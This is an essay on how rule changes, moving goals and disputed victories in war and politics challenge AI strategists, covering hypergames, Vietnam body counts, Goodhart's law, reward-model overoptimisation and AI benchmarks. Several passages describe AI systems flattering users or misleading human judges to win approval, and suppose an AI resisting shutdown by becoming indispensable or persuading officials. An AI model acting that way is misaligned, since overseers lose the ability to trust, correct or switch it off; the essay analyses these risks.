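Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed the fall of France in 1940 as a hypergame. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003) summarises their analysis. French commanders expected Germany to attack either through Belgium or against the Maginot Line, the fortifications further south. They planned to meet an attack through Belgium with forces in the north, and to move those forces south if Germany attacked the Maginot Line instead. Bennett and Dando found no fault with this plan in the game France thought it was playing. But Germany also had the option of attacking through the Ardennes, the forest between those two routes, and took it.

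According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, the French considered the Ardennes "impenetrable" and gave its approaches the lowest priority for defence. The Allies lost in six weeks, although they had 151 divisions on the Western Front against Germany's 135. If all the divisions had been equally effective, Lanchester's square law would have predicted that the Allies could destroy the entire German force with about 68 divisions left.

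The Ardennes may not explain the whole defeat. Many military historians blame outdated doctrine and slow, methodical tactics, although *Trying Not to Lose It* argues that the critical failure came before the German attack. The French knew about the forest but had ruled out a major attack there, and every usable model has to leave out some options that its makers consider hopeless.

A player may also suspect that the enemy has an option nobody on the player's side has thought of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this option as a "virtual" move, whose payoff the player estimates without knowing what the move is. They compare this to a chess program that stops searching at some point and estimates the value of the position.

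Suppose a government expects a war to be worth 3 if the enemy has no surprise and −10 if it has one, while a peace settlement is worth 1. If the government puts the chance of a surprise at 20 per cent, the war is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, which is less than 1, so it should settle. But the government has no good way to check the 20 per cent estimate.

A secret option can even hurt the player who has it. In one of Halpern and Rêgo's examples, A can either end the game, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or let B move. B has a move that would give both players more than 1, but A doesn't know about it. The only B move A knows of would give A 0 and B 2, so A ends the game.

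### Changing the institutions

In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) start with a game tree, Γ, that contains everything the players could physically do. They remove the branches that the rules forbid and define an institution as the smaller tree that remains, Γ′. A player breaks the rules by taking one of the removed branches.

In 1890, for example, the Democratic minority in the US House of Representatives was obstructing business by refusing to answer the roll call, which left the House without a quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a vote. Speaker Thomas Reed told the clerk to count members who were in the room but silent. The Democrats had relied on the Speaker counting a quorum in the usual way, and no rule allowed Reed to count it differently. But his Republican majority supported him, and several weeks later the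 House changed its rules to permit what he had done.

Players can also introduce new options without breaking any rules. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) uses the word "heresthetics" for the art of influencing a decision by manipulating the alternatives and the conditions of choice. His main example is how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 chose a method for electing the American president. Supporters of election by Congress won several votes, including one by 6 states to 3 on 26 July. On 24 August one of them, John Rutledge, proposed that the two houses of Congress vote together. The motion passed by 7 states to 4, but it alarmed the small states, whose equal representation in the Senate would count for less in a joint vote. A motion to use special electors then tied 4 to 4, with two states divided, and the Convention later referred the question to a committee.

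The committee invented the electoral college, which offered something to each group that might oppose election by Congress. Electors would meet in their own states, so distant states wouldn't have to pay for a long journey. State legislatures could let the people choose the electors. Small states got more electors than their populations justified, and an equal vote in the Senate if no candidate won a majority. The Convention moved that deciding vote to the House, where each state would still have one vote, and then approved the plan by 9 states to 2. Supporters of election by Congress had apparently assumed they only had to keep defeating proposals they already knew. The plan surprised them, and two of them asked for an explanation.

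Riker concludes that such inventions come from people who badly want to win and expect to lose. He suspects that Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania put the plan together, but has no direct evidence. Some of Riker's other cases are disputed. Mackie's *Unmanipulating the manipulation* (2009) re-examines Riker's account of Abraham Lincoln's election.

Force can change institutions too. Early in the first century BC, the Roman general Sulla clashed with the Senate over his conduct of a foreign war. He marched his army into Rome, breaking a long tradition that his opponents had relied on to keep it out. He killed, imprisoned or exiled thousands of people and revised the constitution. About forty years later, the Senate removed Julius Caesar as governor of Gaul, which exposed him to prosecution, and he marched on Rome as well. This time the senators could have foreseen the march, because Sulla had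 done the same.

### Could a larger game include all of this?

A game theorist might object that none of these people changed the game, because they were all playing a larger one in which marching on Rome and counting silent Democrats were available moves. Muthoo and Shepsle accept that if the game Γ includes everything a player can do, "breaking the rules" is just a label for some of those choices. Halpern and Rêgo prove a related result, that every game with unaware players can be converted into a standard game in which everyone knows all the moves, and the equilibria of the two games correspond one to one.

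The objection is therefore correct in principle. If someone wrote down the larger game, an AI could practise in it.

Moves that change the rules would make the game larger, but size may not be the worst problem. If each player has 30 ordinary moves and the designers add 10 that change the rules, the number of possible ten-move sequences grows by a factor of (40/30)^10, or about 18. If 20 rules can each be in force or suspended, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of rules. But AlphaZero learned Go from a tiny fraction of its positions, so a program might also learn to generalise across many sets of rules.

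Knowing what to write down is much harder. Halpern and Rêgo's construction assumes a modeller who knows every move, but the designers of a war simulator don't. French officers building one in 1939 might well have made the Ardennes impassable. Testing the simulator on past wars might not have exposed the mistake, just as random test games often missed rare rules in Aguilar Martín's experiment.

The designers would also have to specify what happens after each new move. Muthoo and Shepsle point out that players usually know less about the consequences of breaking a rule than of following it. Reed's colleagues might have supported him or forced him to resign, and he had no earlier Speaker's experience to go by. A simulator would need a probability for each response, and the designers would have little or no data for estimating it.

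Hypergames become more complicated when players also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. If two players each have a view of the game, of the other's view, and of the other's view of their own view, the hypergame contains 2^3 = 8 separate games. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that used hypergames and found that practical applications often simplify the theory.

### Game programs under new rules

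Chess provides a clean test of what happens when the designers do know the new rules. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine existing chess variants with small rule changes. Each training run had a million steps of 4,096 positions, or about 4.1 billion training examples. The programs had no established opponents, so their strength was hard to measure, but the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik helped to assess their play.

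The table gives White's average score when AlphaZero played itself.

| Version | Rule change | 1 second per move | 1 minute per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | Players can't castle | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns can't move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares at any time | 56.8% | 54.0% |

At a minute per move, White's lead over an even score was five times as large in Torpedo chess as in classical chess. Rule changes can also make old habits misleading. In one game of the variant where pawns move only one square, Black put a knight on a square where, in classical chess, White could have attacked both of Black's knights by advancing a pawn two squares.

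AlphaZero's training method therefore works for more than one set of rules. But each new program had an exact simulator of its own variant, and Tomašev and colleagues did not test how a program trained on classical chess would play if the rules suddenly changed. In a war, nobody can pause to train a program on 4.1 billion examples after the enemy does something unexpected.

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used Monopoly, among other games, to study unexpected changes. Researchers alter the board, the rents or the bank's rates, for example, and the programs have to detect the change and adapt. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a tool for making such changes, such as reducing the colour groups of properties from eight to two. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) gives the example of raising the prices of half the properties five- to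 tenfold. A program that kept buying as it had learned to under the old prices would soon go bankrupt.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* tests whether a learner that uses a graph of facts about the game needs less retraining than an ordinary one. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a program that alternates between planning and acting so it can revise its plans during the game. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) uses a version of Monopoly in which a program can't see everything its opponents do, which makes changes harder to detect. All of these tests are easier than war in two respects. The experimenters choose the changes and aren't trying to beat the program, and the goal stays the same, whereas governments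 often change their aims during a war.

Newer AI can adapt quickly when someone explains the new rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote usable simulators for games that Lehrach and colleagues had invented. Unannounced changes are harder. The language models in Aguilar Martín's experiment could not work out a missing rule from examples. An enemy will often try to hide a change for as long as possible, unless the change is a commitment, like blowing up the bridge, that works only if the other side knows about it.

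### Who gains from changing the rules?

A better reasoner should be able to find more of the moves that others overlook, and AI agents have already won by going outside the intended game. Chess skill is poor evidence of this ability, because self-play never rewards a program for finding a move outside the rules. The weaker side also has a strong reason to look for such moves, and if Riker is right about who invents new options, people who expect to lose to an AI would be especially likely to try.

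But a clever idea often needs other people's support. Reed needed his majority, Morris needed the votes of other states, and Sulla needed soldiers who would follow him into Rome. Muthoo and Shepsle suggest that rules last until some coalition is both willing and able to replace them, which depends on who has the guns, votes and money. In the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game, Van Riper found a devastating attack, but the controllers refloated the ships he had sunk. At present, people control the courts, the power stations and the armies, and they can switch off the computer running a program like Stockfish even when it is winning.

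Intelligence doesn't always help with commitments. Schelling observes that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an opponent who is too unintelligent to understand it, and that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn one. The house buyer's trick also depends on a court that will enforce the bet. An AI generally can't sign a contract in its own name, so it would need a person or a company to sign for it.

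Formal control is not always enough, however. Sulla's soldiers obeyed him despite Rome's laws, and an AI might persuade officials to take its side. It could also make switching it off too harmful. Suppose a government would gain 5 from switching off a dangerous AI, but would lose 6 because the AI also runs the country's hospitals and payment systems. The government would leave it on, even though it still controlled the power supply. The AI need not have planned this, since people might have come to depend on it simply because it was useful. If the government kept a backup system that reduced the loss to 2, it would gain more than it lost by switching the AI off.

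## What counts as winning in war and politics?

Players who can change the rules of a conflict can also change what they are trying to achieve. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose book *On War* appeared in 1832, described war as a continuation of policy by other means. On this view, a battle matters only as far as it serves a political aim. Clausewitz also warned that the result of a war is never final, because the defeated state may see it as a temporary setback that later politics can reverse. In chess, by contrast, checkmate settles the result of the game permanently.

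### Aims that move and verdicts that differ

In June 1950 the United States and its allies went to war in Korea to push back a North Korean invasion of the South. By October the North's army was collapsing, and the allies were trying to unite the country. After China intervened, they returned to something like their original aim. The 1953 armistice left the border close to where it had started, so they had achieved their original aim but not unification.

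Outside the Beltway's *Uncle Sam’s Losing Streak* describes a pattern in such changes. It argues that in all but Vietnam of the four American wars it discusses, the United States arguably achieved its realistic objectives quickly and at little cost, then lost by "moving the goalposts". This is a commentator's judgement, and it depends on which objectives count as realistic.

A leader's rewards may also differ from the country's. Suppose a losing government can accept a settlement that costs it one province, or fight on with a 20 per cent chance of victory and an 80 per cent chance of ruin. The country might be better off settling. But a leader who expects prison after any defeat has nothing more to lose by fighting on. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in 2000 that some leaders in this position raise their war aims as the war gets worse, because only a large victory would save them.

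Johnson and Tierney (2006), in *Failing to win*, studied how people decide who won. They contrast "score-keeping", which compares material gains and losses, with "match-fixing", in which expectations, symbolic events and spin skew people's judgment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Failing to Win*, a summary of the book, gives two American examples. The public saw the botched attempt to rescue the crew of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in May 1975 as a triumph, although 41 soldiers died. They saw the 1992–94 intervention in Somalia as a disaster, although it saved thousands of lives.

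Historians also change their verdicts. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how early accounts of the 1962 crisis, many by insiders loyal to President Kennedy, presented it as an American victory won by brilliant management. Later research describes a dangerous draw that owed much to last-minute compromise and luck. *Essence of Victory*, an article on the same crisis, finds that people used few objective criteria to judge it, and that the terms of a settlement can affect these judgments less than earlier biases and the management of public opinion. An AI trained on the early accounts would have received a different reward for the same decisions than one trained on the later research.

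### The body count in Vietnam

According to History News Network, the use of body counts to measure success dates from the later years of the Korean War, when the front had stopped moving much and captured territory no longer showed progress. Vietnam had no stable front, and American strategy there relied heavily on attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them until its leaders gave up. Counting bodies therefore looked like a direct measure of success.

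In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Jones (2026) reports that 64 per cent completed it. Of those, 61 per cent said the body counts were often inflated, and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy losses with one's own, a misleading way to estimate progress. The generals had no clear alternative measure, since 68 per cent thought the war's objectives were less clear than they might have been, or fuzzy enough to need rethinking.

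The pressure to report bodies affected what soldiers did as well as what they wrote down. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who said that many commanders filed false reports to keep their posts. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

A moderate amount of false reporting could make a growing enemy force appear to shrink. Suppose the enemy recruits 10,000 soldiers a month and American units report killing 12,000. The enemy seems to be shrinking by 2,000 a month. If a quarter of the reported deaths are false, the units killed only 9,000 and the enemy is growing by 1,000 a month.

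Even an honest count of the dead could not have shown how many more losses the government in Hanoi would accept. The historian Gregory Daddis examined the Army's measures in his book *No Sure Victory*. A HistoryNet review of the book explains that when the enemy stopped fighting, the Americans could not tell whether it was too weak to continue or was waiting for a better moment. The Army tended to count whatever was easy to count, including shells fired and ambushes set. Crane (2012), in a review also titled *No Sure Victory*, finds Daddis persuasive that the Army's system led it to mistake effort for progress.

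War on the Rocks argues that critics have made too much of the body count. The American commander, General William Westmoreland, was wary of its accuracy, and his headquarters collected more than 180 measures. The overall total may not have been too high, because the enemy also lost soldiers whose bodies the Americans never found. This is a fair defence of Westmoreland, but it gives little reason to think that more data would solve the problem, since War on the Rocks also concludes that none of these measures captured the complexity of the war. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) describes a study by Ben Connable of RAND, which finds the same overreliance on aggregated numbers in assessments of counterinsurgency generally.

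The political scientist Scott Gartner argued in 1997 that wartime organisations follow a few dominant indicators and reconsider their strategy when these change sharply. Organisations that follow different indicators can therefore disagree about whether their own side is winning.

### Who won the war of 1973?

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days and captured territory including Egypt's Sinai peninsula. Gawrych explains in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted a crushing victory because Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had lost the 1956 war on the battlefield but come out of it a hero. Israel won the victory Dayan wanted, but it didn't bring peace with any Arab state, and it left the Israeli army overconfident.

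Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, knew that Egypt could not defeat Israel outright, so he planned a limited war that would inflict heavy losses and improve Egypt's position in negotiations. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai and beat back a counterattack two days later. On 14 October an Egyptian offensive failed, and Israeli forces soon crossed the canal in the other direction. By the second ceasefire, on 25 October, they had surrounded 30,000 to 40,000 Egyptian soldiers. In the north, Israeli forces were within 40 kilometres of the Syrian capital, Damascus.

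An umpire who stopped the war at that point would have declared Israel the winner. But more than 2,800 Israelis had died, in a country of just over three million that had expected its next war to be short, with few losses. An official inquiry blamed senior officers, public anger spread to the politicians, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, resigned in April 1974. In March 1979 Sadat signed a peace treaty in which Israel agreed to return all of the Sinai.

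| Date | Measure | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 1973 | Ground gained since the attack | Egypt |
| 25 October 1973 | Position of the armies | Israel |
| April 1974 | Whose leader had survived the war politically | Egypt |
| March 1979 | Who would hold the Sinai | Egypt |
| March 1979 | Peace between the two countries | Both |

Egypt and Israel still remember the 1973 war differently. Egypt Today's *President Sisi attends 42nd Cultural Symposium of Armed Forces* (2025) reports on an official commemoration of the "victory" 52 years later. The Jerusalem Post puts Egypt's dead at between 8,000 and 20,000 but notes that Israelis regard the war as a catastrophe.

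Liebman (1993), in *The Myth of Defeat*, finds the usual explanations for this gloom unconvincing. Israelis celebrate the war of 1948, although more than 6,000 of them died in it and the death rate was at least ten times as high as in 1973, because the population was only a fifth as large. Israel gave up the Sinai under a treaty that most Israelis welcomed. Liebman argues that they could have credited the 1973 war with bringing peace and remembered it with pride.

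The last row of the table raises a further difficulty, because peace is not zero-sum. Ismail (2022) notes in *Political economy of superhuman AI* that it isn't always clear what "superhuman" would mean in games where both sides can gain. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and continuing increases the total they will share. Reasoning backwards from the last turn leads a player to stop at once. In experiments with long versions, most people continue at their first chance and earn much more. A program that always stopped immediately could finish ahead of its opponent and still earn far less than ordinary people do when they play each other.

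### What a learner would make of this

The treaty came about 2,000 days after Sadat's attack. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. If each step is a day and γ is 0.999, the treaty would have counted for 14 per cent of its full value on the day of the attack. If γ is 0.99, it would have counted for about two billionths. The designers' choice of γ could therefore determine whether the system learned that attacking was a good idea.

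The system would also have to work out which decisions deserved credit for the treaty. The treaty followed the successful crossing, but it also followed Sadat's failed offensive of 14 October and the superpowers' intervention, which saved the surrounded troops and which, according to Gawrych, nobody in Egypt could have predicted. AlphaZero could separate good moves from lucky ones over millions of games, but the 1973 war happened once. More histories of the war would not settle the dispute over its result either, because Egyptian and Israeli verdicts differ consistently, so their differences would not average out like random errors.

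When a reward comes late, designers often add an easier measure along the way, as OpenAI did when it rewarded its Dota 2 program for collecting gold. The risk is described by Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording paraphrases a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose headquarters puts pressure x on its units to report enemy dead, on a scale from 0 to 10. The units report 10x dead a week, while real progress is 6x − x². The 6x term is the gain from extra fighting against armed enemies. The x² term is the harm from reckless missions, dead civilians and decisions based on false reports, which grows faster as the pressure rises.

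| Pressure | Reported dead | Real progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −40 |

The number of reported dead and real progress rise together up to a pressure of 3, so an early trial would suggest that the measure works. A learner that maximised the number of reported dead would raise the pressure to 10. OpenAI could check its reward for gold against games won, but headquarters in Vietnam could not check the reported dead against the outcome of the war until it was over.

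### Training when nothing can mark the answer

AI companies face a milder version of this problem whenever they train a language model on something that no program can mark, such as giving advice or writing a briefing. The longest-established method uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

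1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. If A leads by one point, people are expected to prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour, like the one that kept Cicero close to human play.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller parts. For a briefing on a ceasefire, it might award 5 points for stating the terms correctly and 3 for explaining who will monitor them, and deduct 4 for an invented source. Another AI, or a copy of the same one, can apply the rubric. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, partly by having it judge its own answers against rubrics. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave, which it also uses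 to train them.

These methods have produced very useful assistants, but they fail in ways that Kinnard's generals might recognise. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. AI judges are also biased, including towards longer answers.

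Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising such a reward in 2022. They treated the scores from one large reward model as the true scores, trained smaller reward models to imitate them, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the true scores rose and then fell. For one method of optimisation, the true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The invented formula for Vietnam has the same shape. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

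Human judges can be misled too. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win people's approval on difficult reading questions and programming tasks, giving the judges only a few minutes to check each answer. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the judges approved their wrong answers more often.

A war plan would be even harder to judge, because raters could say only whether it looked convincing. French generals in 1939 would probably have given a plan for a German attack through the Ardennes low ratings, and an AI trained on those ratings would have learned not to suggest it.

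### Does a player need an agreed score?

A player can pursue its own goal even if people disagree about who won. Sadat wanted the Sinai back and could tell whether Egypt had it, whatever Israelis thought of the war. An AI with its own goal would be in the same position. Strategy is therefore possible when the result is disputed, but training is still a problem. The AI has to learn which actions lead to the outcome it wants, and if that outcome takes six years, it needs some earlier sign that its actions are working.

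Survival, territory and control of resources are obvious candidates for such signs, since they help with almost any goal. They are also harder to fake than a body count, and in a conventional war, captured towns and crossed rivers usually show who is winning. An AI could therefore learn a lot about fighting from a reward for territory. But the same reward would have counted Napoleon's advance to Moscow in 1812 as a success, though he lost most of his invading army. Israel's conquests in 1967 roughly quadrupled the territory it controlled, and the Sinai wells supplied over half the oil it needed, but the conquests also gave Egypt a reason to fight again. Territory is useful only up to a point, and deciding where that point lies still requires a judgement about the final aim.

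It is easier to tell whether someone has seized power than whether they have used it well. American forces took Baghdad three weeks after invading Iraq in 2003, and Saddam Hussein's government had clearly fallen. The Washington Institute attributes the American failures in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan to defining victory as the reform of whole societies, which was all but impossible to achieve by military means. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for seven days, a crude test that gives a quick answer. An AI whose only goal was to stop people from switching it off would have a similarly clear test and could ignore most of what makes governing hard. The lack of a clear reward is a weak objection for that kind of goal, though the shortage of realistic practice would still be a serious obstacle.

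In politics, a player can also influence the people who judge who won. A government that has lost a war can stay in office if enough voters believe it won, and a rebel general may need only to convince the other generals that the coup has already succeeded. In such cases, Johnson and Tierney's "match-fixing" is a way of winning. Rewarding language models for people's approval directly trains a related skill, and Wen and colleagues found that it can make the models more convincing even when they are wrong.

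## Can general reasoning replace practice in a simulator?

People advise governments on wars they have never fought, using what they learned from books, jobs and other people. The AI Futures Project argues that a good enough AI could likewise rely mostly on skills it learned elsewhere. Large language models are the obvious candidates, since they were trained on accounts of most recorded wars and can discuss a crisis that nobody prepared them for. Their usefulness in a real conflict depends partly on how they learned to reason.

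### From predicting text to solving problems

A network is first trained to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in trillions of words of text, mostly written by people. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual token, so raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. Predicting well takes some knowledge of the subject. For example, a network that has learned that besieged cities run out of food will better predict the next sentence in the history of a siege.

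Developers then apply reinforcement learning to checkable tasks, whose results a program can mark right or wrong, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times. Attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that this stage raised its R1-Zero model's score from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on a competition for American high-school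 students, with no human solutions to imitate during the reinforcement learning.

As in self-play, the model produces its own training data and an automatic check supplies the reward. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength, which keeps the games close. A language model has no such opponent here, so its developers must find problems that it can solve some of the time. It can solve some because it was first trained on human text. If a proof needs 40 correct steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, about one attempt in 68 succeeds. If that probability were 0.5, about one attempt in a trillion would succeed.

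Ordinary maths and coding problems also don't adapt to a model's usual approach, whereas AlphaZero's opponent exploited every weakness it could find. A model could become extremely good at these problems without any practice against an opponent.

### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published new mathematical results from an internal model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can approximate the best solution even slightly better than the standard methods do. Many of the proofs, including that one, come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

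More results followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the formal proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean.

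All of this fits the simulator objection. The rules of logic are fixed, Lean applies them exactly, and a proof either passes or fails. A proof checker is also a kind of exact simulator, because it takes the current state of a proof and a proposed step and returns the next state or a rejection.

But Domingos had called games "a very, very unusual thing", and mathematics is much less unusual. A mathematician can introduce any definition, whereas a chess player chooses from a few dozen legal moves. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a new kind of error-correcting code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for many years, called the code "alien craziness".

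The model also needed little effort per problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service, though that average covers only published results and excludes failed attempts. Even so, one model solved problems in number theory, quantum computing and algorithm design, whereas AlphaZero had to train from scratch for each variant of chess. For tasks that a program can check, general reasoning has already replaced a great deal of task-specific practice.

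Checking also let the model contradict the experts whose writing it had learned from. OpenAI's October results refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. They also settled a problem that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, in the opposite direction from what most researchers expected. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the example of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. An AI had found a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps, and in November an AI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent could fall to 2.

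An AI strategist with an equally unpopular idea would have no such way to prove it. Even if French generals had sent some tanks through the Ardennes as a test in 1939, they would have learned whether tanks could get through, but not whether the German army could exploit the crossing.

The proofs are also hard to read. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to follow without help from an AI, and OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to make sense of. A model rewarded for passing a checker like Lean doesn't have to write clearly, because Lean will accept an incomprehensible proof. A war plan has to be clear enough for soldiers and allies to understand and carry out.

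### Tasks that are hard to mark

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

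The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal ratios on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress.

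METR's standard tasks also suit reinforcement learning. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that sometimes nobody has made clear what needs to be done. Many tasks in war are like this too.

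So METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, a model designs a new test for AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. In another, the model rates philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models rated arguments worse than people did. But METR placed the best designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

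These tests show that skill spreads beyond checkable tasks but lags on the others. They don't show how large the lag is, because researchers' opinions of a design have no natural unit like hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from companies' internal records that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Programmers can usually test such code, so a lack of clear rewards can't fully explain the failures. Real software has thousands of connected parts and a history that new staff take months to learn.

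Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks if it followed the same trend. Naam argues that the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, though four months is a short period for judging that.

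For now, people make the decisions that are hardest to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents handle increasingly complex research tasks, but that people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### Games without instructions

A more direct test is to give a general model an unfamiliar game and no time to practise. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to do this. Its small games are played on a coloured grid and come with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score for a level is based on the number of actions people needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared. If people take 10 actions and the AI takes 50, the AI scores (10/50)² = 4 per cent.

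At the launch in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading language models scored below 1 per cent. The squared ratio gives very little credit for slow solutions, so these scores are lower than a simple count of solved levels would be. Companies have since released several much stronger generations of models, so the launch scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But they show that models already excellent at mathematics and programming could still be very inefficient at finding out what a simple game was about.

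*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) compares general reasoning with practice on games with known rules. The researchers took a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it on easy levels of four games, including Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and PushT, where the player pushes a T-shaped block into place. The model learned to draw what each move would lead to and to use the picture when choosing the next move. They then tested it on harder levels against general-purpose models without this training, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

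| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol, seeing every move | Small trained model, seeing every move | GPT-5.6 Sol, ten moves at a time | Small trained model, ten moves at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 0% | 84% | 1% | 7% |
| Maze | 48% | 62% | 34% | 21% |
| Sokoban | 32% | 47% | 23% | 15% |
| PushT | 0% | 42% | 0% | 9% |

When the players saw the true position after every move, the small model, which had learned by practice, won at all four games. Some of GPT-5.6's trouble may have come from reading the pictures rather than from planning. When the players had to commit to ten moves at a time, GPT-5.6 did better at mazes and Sokoban, where careful reasoning can replace checking the position after each move. The small model still won at Pacman, where the ghosts move on their own, and at PushT, which depends on the physics of contact.

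The researchers also replaced the small model's imagined pictures with true ones while it planned five moves at a time. Its success rate rose from 37 to 81 per cent in Pacman, but only from 40 to 43 per cent in Sokoban. In Sokoban nothing moves unless the player pushes it, so the imagined pictures were already good enough. In Pacman, which is slightly more like a conflict, they were the model's main weakness.

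### Running a shop

In business, an AI has a clear reward, money, but people can surprise it. In February 2025 Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine for months. The model starts with $500, emails suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. A formula decides how much customers buy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished five runs with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but some of its runs collapsed after it misread a delivery date or a charge. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 in a harder version that covers a full year, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make $63,000.

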